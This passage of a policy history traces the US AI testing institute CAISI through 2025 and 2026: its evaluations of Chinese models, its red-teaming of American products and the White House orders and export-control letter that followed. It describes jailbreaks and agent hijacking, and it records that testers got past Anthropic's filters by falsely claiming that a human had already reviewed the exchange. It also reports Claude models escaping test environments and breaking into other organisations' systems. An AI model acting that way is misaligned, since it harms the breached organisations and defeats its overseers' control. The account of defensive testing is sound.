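| Other governments | Work with their institutes on testing | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology | Added |

The word "demonstrable" seemed to leave little room for dangers that nobody had yet shown, such as a model escaping human control. The institute also had the awkward task of judging American companies' models impartially while helping to defend those companies against foreign regulation.

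### What the Action Plan added

The July 2025 Action Plan gave the institute a longer list of work. It has more than 90 recommended actions, over 25 of which name NIST directly, according to NIST (2026). The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing with the president's science adviser, describes many of those that involve the institute:

- Lead the testing of frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.
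- Help collect intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects.
- Help write security standards for data centres that handle sensitive government work.
- Strengthen the government's ability to respond to AI incidents.
- Give priority to research on how AI systems work, how to keep them under human control and how to make them resist attacks.

The plan also called for research on whether Chinese frontier models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and for NIST to publish the results where appropriate.

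The research on human control is surprising after the June statement, because it was a central concern of the people who had wanted a safety institute. But these were recommendations, and the plan could not give the institute money to carry them out.

### Testing DeepSeek and Kimi

On 30 September 2025, the institute published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had attracted users worldwide that January. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, including private ones that the institute had built with universities and other agencies.

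Two of the tests concerned security. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model ignores its own safety rules. In a hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of doing its user's task. The main results were:

- The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20% more tasks.
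- With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to obey a hijacker.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.
- An American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

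The American model in the cost comparison was GPT-5 mini, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The comparison is fair for a buyer who needs only DeepSeek's level of performance, but it does not show how DeepSeek's prices compare with those of the strongest American models.

Lutnick said the report showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that a business has good reason not to let a DeepSeek agent handle email and passwords without extra protection. It covers only one company and does not show that DeepSeek built in anything malicious. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, pointed out that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or data theft. Some hijacked agents did steal login details, but only in a simulation, following instructions the testers had hidden.

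In November the institute tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had released that month. These are some of the scores in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking puzzles | 73.5 | 46.9 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting known software flaws | 65.6 | 66.7 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
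| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 63.0 | 66.7 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 89.8 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| SMT 2025 | Contest mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 93.1 | 86.2 |

NIST judged Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The scores mostly support this, though Kimi scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek V3.1 at exploiting known flaws. The American lead varied widely by subject. All four models nearly tied on the exam questions, and Kimi beat GPT-5 in one mathematics contest.

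The testers also found that Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points when it was questioned in Chinese but only 7% in English, so most American users would have seen few of them. Few people were using Kimi. A month after its release, it had a tenth as many downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face as DeepSeek R1 had at the same point.

### Testing American models and agents

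OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with the institute under their 2024 agreements. Both companies described the results on 12 September 2025. Two weeks later, NIST published *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

The institute's testers had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two ordinary software flaws that at first seemed harmless because other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about half the time, and could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI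 fixed the problem within one business day.

The institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's filters for detecting jailbreaks, including before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers got past early versions by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the exchange. Another attack led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of just patching them. Both companies chose what to disclose and had reason to present the partnership as a success, but they described specific flaws in their own products, which makes their accounts more believable than general praise would be.

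The institute began its work on hijacking before it was renamed. In January 2025 it published experiments that used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich, to attack agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On its website, NIST now presents these experiments as CAISI's work. The institute later built its own imitation of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and wrote a program that improves attacks by trial and error.

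By early 2026 it had also helped analyse a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models, according to NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Attacks that worked on the more secure models often worked on the less secure ones, but the reverse was rare, so attacks that work on the most secure models are especially useful for testing the rest.

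The institute then moved towards standards. In January 2026 it asked the public how developers should secure AI agents, as ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes, and received about 400 submissions. The next month it launched an initiative to help industry write agent standards, support open-source protocols and study agents' security and identity, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026).

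CAISI had also gained partners. By March 2026, NIST listed agreements with frontier developers, the British institute and the General Services Administration, which buys products for other agencies. The developers also waived their usual terms of service so testers could try to break their models' safeguards. Other agreements gave CAISI private benchmarks and data from organisations such as RAND and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. CAISI has since renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

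### Money and staff

| | Early 2025 | Latest figure up to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's staff | About 30, according to Bloomberg Law | No separate figure in NIST's staffing and budget updates |
| All NIST staff | About 3,400 | About 420 fewer by May 2025 |
| The institute's budget | $10 million for fiscal 2025 | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 |
| All NIST funding | $1.16 billion for fiscal 2025 | $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026 |

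The institute's budget stayed at its 2024 level, according to FedScoop, even though its tasks grew. For fiscal 2026, Congress set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI, according to the budget newsletter Federal Budget IQ. CAISI could therefore receive less than $10 million.

Congress gave NIST more than twice the $832 million that Trump had requested for the whole agency in fiscal 2026. But the money was slow to arrive. Gates and Szakal (2026) reported in *NIST Budget Update* on 27 March, almost halfway through the fiscal year, that the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan.

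### How much of the old institute survived

The institute's technical staff kept their jobs in the March 2025 firings, and within six months the institute was breaking into one of OpenAI's main products with the company's permission. The reporters who had written the institute off in February had good evidence that officials were planning deep cuts, but they treated the planned cuts as certain.

When Lutnick announced the new name, MacKenzie welcomed it for ARI as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The testing supports this view. The institute kept its agreements with two developers, its British partner, its interest in hacking and biological weapons, and a line of agent research it had started under Biden.

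Carvao (2025) argued in an opinion piece that the new name marked a deeper shift, from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competition. He was right about much of the institute's work outside testing. The consortium's agreement no longer included research on bias, and the institute had to measure Chinese propaganda and oppose foreign regulation. In March 2026, NIST put the spread of AI through the American economy first among the institute's five focus areas. NIST's overview of the institute's guidelines did not mention the draft guide to preventing misuse of powerful models.

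The institute's loss of public accountability is clearest in how it reported results. In late 2024 it published its own findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 it published detailed evaluations of Chinese models, while the public learned about flaws in American products mainly from the companies that made them. The confidentiality probably helped the institute get deep access, but it left outsiders with little way to check how safe the American products were.

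By early 2026, Congress was treating the institute as an established part of the government. In January, the Republican-led House Science Committee described it as a "hub for AI technical expertise" and noted its origins under Biden without complaint. In April, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) wrote to the leaders of the spending committees to ask for full funding of NIST's AI work in the next budget.

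## April to October 2026: the government returns to testing models before release

Until spring 2026, the government's testing of American models was a small Commerce Department programme that the White House mostly left alone. On 2 June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let security officials examine their most capable models before release. Ten days later, his Commerce Secretary sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to take two models offline for all customers.

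### The model that Anthropic held back

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos and declined to release it to the public because the model was so good at breaking into software. It gave a version called Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of technology companies, banks and other organisations so they could fix flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything similar. On 2 June, Anthropic said it had added another 150 organisations (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

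Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, were among the first to react. They called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting and warned them about the model.

They had some reason for alarm. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure that it was much better in practice at finding them. If the trend held, other developers would have similar models within a year, whatever Anthropic did with its own. OpenAI soon released GPT-5.5-Cyber, which added to the concern in Washington, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

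It was also easy for this administration to take hacking seriously. Lutnick had kept it in the institute's mission as one of the "demonstrable risks", and the likely victims were banks, hospitals and the government.

By May, White House officials were drafting an order on vetting new models. Reporters learned that the NSA would have a role, and Politico published a draft. One outline asked developers for 90 days of access before a public release. Trump cancelled a signing planned for 21 May, then signed a lighter version without a ceremony on 2 June.

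### The order of 2 June

Most of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) is about defending computers. Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen military and civilian networks. The Treasury had the same deadline to set up a clearinghouse where the government, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could share the work of finding and patching software flaws. Without one, several organisations might scan the same program with the same AI model while nobody checked others. Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

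Section 3 deals with testing models. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to design the scheme. They had to consult other officials, including NIST's director. A release under the scheme would go like this:

1. A developer with a model in progress asks the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
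2. Officials run the model through a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA director decides whether it is above the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and CISA.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then gives the model to "trusted partners", which it has chosen together with the government. These might be banks or power companies that need time to protect themselves.
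5. The developer releases the model to everyone else when it likes.

In the text on the White House website, the 30-day period comes before the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, although news reports described it as a period before public release. The order doesn't specify how long partners can have the model before the public does, so the government could see a model well over a month before its public release.

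The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The institute could still test it under its own agreements with developers.

Keeping the threshold secret prevents developers from training models to score just below it, and avoids publishing a benchmark of hacking tasks that would be useful to hackers. But it also means a developer cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered. It has to ask, and if it chooses not to, the NSA may be unable to test the model before its public release.

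Section 3 ends with an assurance to the industry that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This clause limits what officials can do under section 3 but does not affect their powers under other laws, so Defense One overstated its effect by reporting it as a ban on licensing.

### How people received it

The White House presented the order as a continuation of its earlier policy. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), listed the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" first among Trump's achievements. In a social media post that O'Brien quoted, the White House said it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

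Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed it too, but said the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order "a step in the right direction". But he worried about the discretion it gave the NSA director, who would decide which models deserved scrutiny by criteria that outsiders could not see. He thought the government could "weaponize" this discretion against a company it was fighting with, and named Anthropic, which was in a legal dispute with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

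Officials restricted Anthropic's models ten days later, but they used a different power to do it.

### The Fable 5 letter

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use. It was a limited version of the company's stronger model, Mythos 5. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking, and it passed some requests to a weaker model.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Department of Commerce. Howard Lutnick had signed it, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Citing national security, the department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

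The letter did not mention American users, but they lost access too. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in California as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking connections from abroad. It would have had to know the nationality of each user, and it had released the model to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, announced that the company had to disable both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

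The government's concern seems to have come from Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also builds its own models. Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack, and Amazon's chief executive reportedly called officials about it.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the method consisted largely of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any trick.

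In its defence, Anthropic distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which get a model to help with a particular task that its safeguards should have blocked, from universal ones, which open up a wide range of forbidden abilities. The company said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that every developer's safeguards are vulnerable to narrow ones. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

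Anthropic's argument is hard to dismiss, even though the company had an obvious interest in making the problem look small and the government never published its side. Defenders read code and fix its flaws every day, and a model that can find a flaw for them can find the same flaw for an attacker. Safeguards that blocked the request completely would also have blocked much of the model's legitimate use.

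Some outside experts were blunter. Chris McGuire, who had argued for tighter chip controls, called the blanket restriction "highly questionable" and its use of deemed exports "just absurd", according to the law firm Steptoe. A group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos wrote in an open letter that the government had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it.

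Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, described the directive as the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose. Customers sent requests to computers that Anthropic controlled and received answers, but Anthropic had not been sending the model itself abroad. At the time, BIS still did not count renting out computing power as an export, and no court has decided whether a chatbot's answers to a foreigner can count as one.

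The Associated Press, in a report carried by Broadband Breakfast (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models.

On 26 June, after two weeks of negotiations, the government told Anthropic it could again provide Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress". The public regained access to Fable 5 later.

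### The framework finished in August

While Fable 5 was offline, officials were still designing the scheme that Trump had ordered. By early July, they were negotiating with developers over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to a Financial Times report cited in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). At the end of the month, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the questions that remained open, including how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models, and whether the scheme was really voluntary.

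The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but answered none of these questions publicly. An official told CBS News that the framework was complete and that companies would come to the White House on 4 August to discuss it, but did not describe its contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

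Nobody outside the scheme can therefore tell which models have been through it, or whether any have. Some secrecy makes sense, since a list of the most dangerous hacking tasks would help attackers. It is less clear why the government had to hide procedural details such as how long a review takes, what happens when a developer disagrees with the NSA director, and how officials choose trusted partners. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, so a bank that was not chosen would want to know why. Members of Congress were already attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

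In April, officials had worried about people using models to hack. But the White House finished the framework weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems on their own, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents.

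A benchmark of hacking ability can show that a model is able to break into a bank, but not whether it will try to without being asked. These incidents happened while companies were running their own tests, so a model could cause one before its developer had offered it to the government for testing.

### Whether the scheme is voluntary

On paper it is. A developer can refuse to take part, and the order contains no penalty for refusing.

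Developers do have to consider what else the government can do to them. Lutnick's letter cut off one of the world's leading models on a Friday evening, without a hearing or published evidence, and companies have few grounds for challenging export decisions in court. The government is also a large customer. Tucker's report in August described technology companies pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. A company that turned down the NSA would have to wonder how officials would treat its next release or contract bid.

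But Anthropic had already done roughly what the new scheme would later ask for when Commerce restricted Fable 5, three days after the model's release, so the letter was not a punishment for refusing to cooperate. Anthropic said that it had worked with the government, the British institute and private testers in the weeks before the launch, and that together they had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards.

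This affects whether developers will want to join. In many industries, a company that passes a government inspection gets some protection in return, or at least knows what standard it has met. Section 3 offers neither, so a developer can hand over its model for a month, fix whatever the testers find, and still receive a letter the following week.

The letters also have limits. This one formally covered only foreigners, and it stopped American use because Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones. If a company checked its users' nationality in advance, it could keep serving Americans, and the government could not use a letter to keep its model off the American market. The threat would still be serious, because the company would lose its foreign customers and could not let its own foreign researchers use the model.

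The scheme is voluntary in law, and there is no public evidence that officials have threatened anyone for staying out. It is less voluntary in practice, because the government asking for cooperation has shown it can shut a model down without the scheme. Anthropic proposed making that power explicit, writing that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". That would be formally stricter than anything in the June order, but companies would know the rules and could appeal to a court.

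### Biden's order and Trump's compared

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found that some tasks in the June order resemble those in Biden's. But the two presidents took nearly opposite approaches to learning what new models could do. The table compares the parts of each order that deal with developers, quoting Biden's from the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

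| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | The president's general authority; no statute that binds developers |
| Trigger | Computation: more than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Ability: the NSA director finds that the model is above a hacking threshold |
| Dangers covered | Hacking, biological and other weapons, evading human control | Hacking |
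| When the government learns of a model | When a company plans or starts training | Before release to trusted partners, if the developer offers access |
| Who tests | The developer, which reports its results | The government, using a classified benchmark |
| What is public | The thresholds and the duty to report, but not the answers | The order, but not the benchmark, the threshold or the framework |
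| What is compulsory for developers | Reporting training plans, security measures and test results | Nothing |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Trump's trigger is better targeted than Biden's computation threshold because the NSA can examine what a model does, while computation was only a proxy for ability. Biden's threshold would have missed a small model with unusual hacking skill and included a huge but harmless one.

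Biden's trigger let a company calculate in advance whether it had to report, and it gave the government earlier warning. The June order relies on developers to come forward, and officials see the model when the developer has spent most of the money and is close to launch.

Warner's remark about redoing what Trump had dismantled is therefore only partly right. Trump dismantled compulsory reporting and has not brought it back. The institute had continued to test models before release under agreements from 2024, so the June order expanded testing that he had kept.

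As the bottom row of the table shows, neither order let the government stop a release. But in June 2026 the government in effect recalled a model. Lutnick relied on export controls, a power that Biden's officials had also held.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. The White House announced the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), and *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) identifies it as Executive Order 14434. Trump had used the new name at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior" intelligence. "Super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to *Trump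 orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The order covers agencies' letters, websites, press statements, reports and policy documents. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) quotes the text as stating that, where the order applies, the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old term. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and agencies do not have to change documents they have already issued. The order sets no date for the switch.

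The new term has almost no legal effect. Trump defined "super intelligence" by pointing to the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress wrote into the U.S. Code in 2020. The statute is unchanged, so NIST's legal duties still concern "artificial intelligence", whatever term NIST now uses. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to propose a new definition for Congress to consider.

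The change makes policy harder to read. Researchers and companies usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that outperforms the best human minds at nearly everything. In federal documents, the term now covers anything that meets the statutory definition of AI, including software that recommends which benefit applications a caseworker should check first. Dickey pointed out in *AI by any other name?* that organisations will have to handle the new vocabulary in their compliance programmes while the old vocabulary remains in law.

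Agencies have been slow to adopt the new term. Three days after the order, the White House website still had a page titled "Lead the World in AI". Some agencies were using the old term in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), even though Trump had called people who did not use the new one "the enemy".

Trump also used the name for a new task force. On 4 October, he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. Trump again gave an intelligence official a central role in AI policy, as he had when he put the NSA director in charge of designating models.

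### The companies' accord

Within a few hours of signing the naming order, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a safety agreement with them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the same six companies but calls the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

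The companies agreed to set up four layers of control over their frontier models, which Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use. These cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure that their models do not break into other systems in unintended ways.
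2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

Banks organise their risk controls in a similar way. A manager who wants to launch a model on time has a reason to overlook a warning, so it helps if someone outside the project also reports to the board. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

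But banks also have government examiners who can fine them. The accord creates no legal duties, and none of its four layers gives a federal agency the job of checking the other three. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord does go further than the June order in one respect, because its first layer covers how models behave as well as how well they can hack.

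The participating executives and officials disagreed about how much they had achieved. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The text is compatible with both views, since it states that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

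Until then, the accord has the same weakness as the promises Biden's officials collected from sixteen companies. Both depend on whoever is running each company. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia and stepped down as its chief executive less than two months later.

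## The institute under White House direction, April to November 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, the institute was the natural agency for the government to consult because it already tested models for this kind of danger. Its staff continued that testing for the rest of the year. But the White House reportedly pushed out a new director within days, had the institute delete an announcement and told it to stop publishing reports on models.

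### Three leaders in three months

In April, the Department of Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the institute. He left four days later. According to MeriTalk, The Washington Post reported that officials had asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic.

Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Even so, the National Security Agency was already using Mythos Preview.

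In Commerce's milder version, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose someone else. That would make him an unsuccessful candidate rather than a director whom the White House fired. But Commerce did not explain why it had changed its mind so quickly, and there is no sign that anyone doubted his ability.

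His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Commerce introduced him as the institute's "next Director" and did not call the job temporary. When he resigned in July, a Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been meant to be temporary.

Arvind Raman, NIST's director, then also became acting head of the institute. He had been at NIST for only three weeks. According to NIST (2026), he was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University. Commerce said it expected to announce a permanent director "in the coming weeks". ABC News reported that it had not done so by 8 November, and NIST's list of institute news in early December did not include an appointment.

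The institute was losing other people too. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* named Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, as an example of the institute's technical talent. By late August, CNN was describing him as a former adviser.

### The agreements that disappeared from the website

On 5 May, the institute announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements covered tests before and after release and research on AI security, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Including OpenAI and Anthropic, the institute now had agreements with five leading American developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the move a sharp change from the White House's earlier focus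 on rapid innovation.

A few days later, the institute deleted the announcement at the White House's request. The White House said it would conflict with the order Trump was planning to sign, CNN's Gold reported in *‘It feels like early COVID’*. The order he signed on 2 June does not seem to conflict with the announcement, since it set up a separate scheme and did not change the institute's agreements. Officials may have had an earlier draft in mind, because under one outline developers would have been asked for much longer access.

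When the web page was deleted, the public lost the official description of what the companies had agreed to. The deletion did not itself cancel the agreements, and Transformer's sources said in July that the institute was still testing frontier models.

### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

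The Journal linked the instruction to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Asked about it, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said only that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort". Some officials were unhappy that the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing.

Gold found that the White House had also told the institute to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies.

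Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He welcomed the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency to work alongside the institute. But he argued that published results help outside researchers build better tests, and that the institute's work on DeepSeek's security flaws helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the officials to allow publication "to the extent possible".

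Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Howard Lutnick on 13 August in a letter focused on China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna said the institute had stopped publishing results on party propaganda in Chinese models, although Trump's Action Plan had asked for them. He also asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the deleted announcement and the halt on reports, and gave him until 1 September to answer.

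Neither man appears to have received a public reply. When the Associated Press asked about the institute in November, the White House did not answer its specific questions and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

### How many evaluations the public has seen

There was less publishing to stop than the coverage suggested. In its May announcement, the institute put the number of evaluations it had completed at more than 40, according to the Miami Herald. It had published reports on only a few of them:

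| Model tested | Developer | Report published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic, United States | November 2024 |
| o1 | OpenAI, United States | December 2024 |
| Three DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China | September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | Late 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | May 2026 |
| *Officials halt public reports* | | *June 2026* |
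| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Between August and October 2026 |

By the time of the halt, the institute had published five reports covering seven models. It has since published three more. These numbers may not be comparable with the 40, because testing one model for hacking and again for biology could count as two evaluations. Still, the institute has never made most of its testing public.

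When the halt came, the institute had not published a report on an American model since December 2024. The institute was then testing the most capable American models yet, and the halt made reports on them less likely.

Reports on Chinese models resumed within six weeks. The institute finished its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July, two weeks before the White House completed its testing framework. Officials did not say whether they had lifted the halt or decided that it did not apply to Chinese models.

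GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it. The institute judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In hacking, it was close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. It resisted jailbreaks and hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models, but it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison. Six days later, NIST published a test of Kimi K3 that the institute had run with its British counterpart.

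The summary in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports Khanna's complaint because it has no finding on Communist Party talking points, which the institute had measured in both of its 2025 reports on Chinese models. The summary does not show whether the institute had stopped running those tests or only stopped publishing the results.

The institute also kept publishing guidance. In October it joined the NSA (2026), CISA and others in advising organisations on preparing for AI incidents, a few months after agents had escaped from companies' own tests. On 24 November it released draft advice on measuring "uplift", which is how much better someone can do a task with a model than without it. The public can comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

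The institute's partners can publish too. FedScoop reported that Scale AI released the DualChem benchmark itself in October, although the government had chosen chemistry as the subject. The Associated Press therefore exaggerated when it wrote in November that the institute had "stopped publishing its research".

### Testing models without deciding what happens to them

The institute seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the models could do. But Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the decision, which it attributed to a struggle among people with access to Trump, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

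OpenAI received a similar request in the same period. White House officials wanted the company to limit its strongest model to partners they had approved, but later let it release the model widely. Transformer found that the institute had little part in that decision as well.

Johnson gave a more flattering account in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, writing that the White House had made the institute's work one of its main ways of telling which models were a real jump in ability. Both accounts can be right, because officials could use the institute's measurements even though neither they nor the companies were legally required to act on them.

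### A third name and an informal boss

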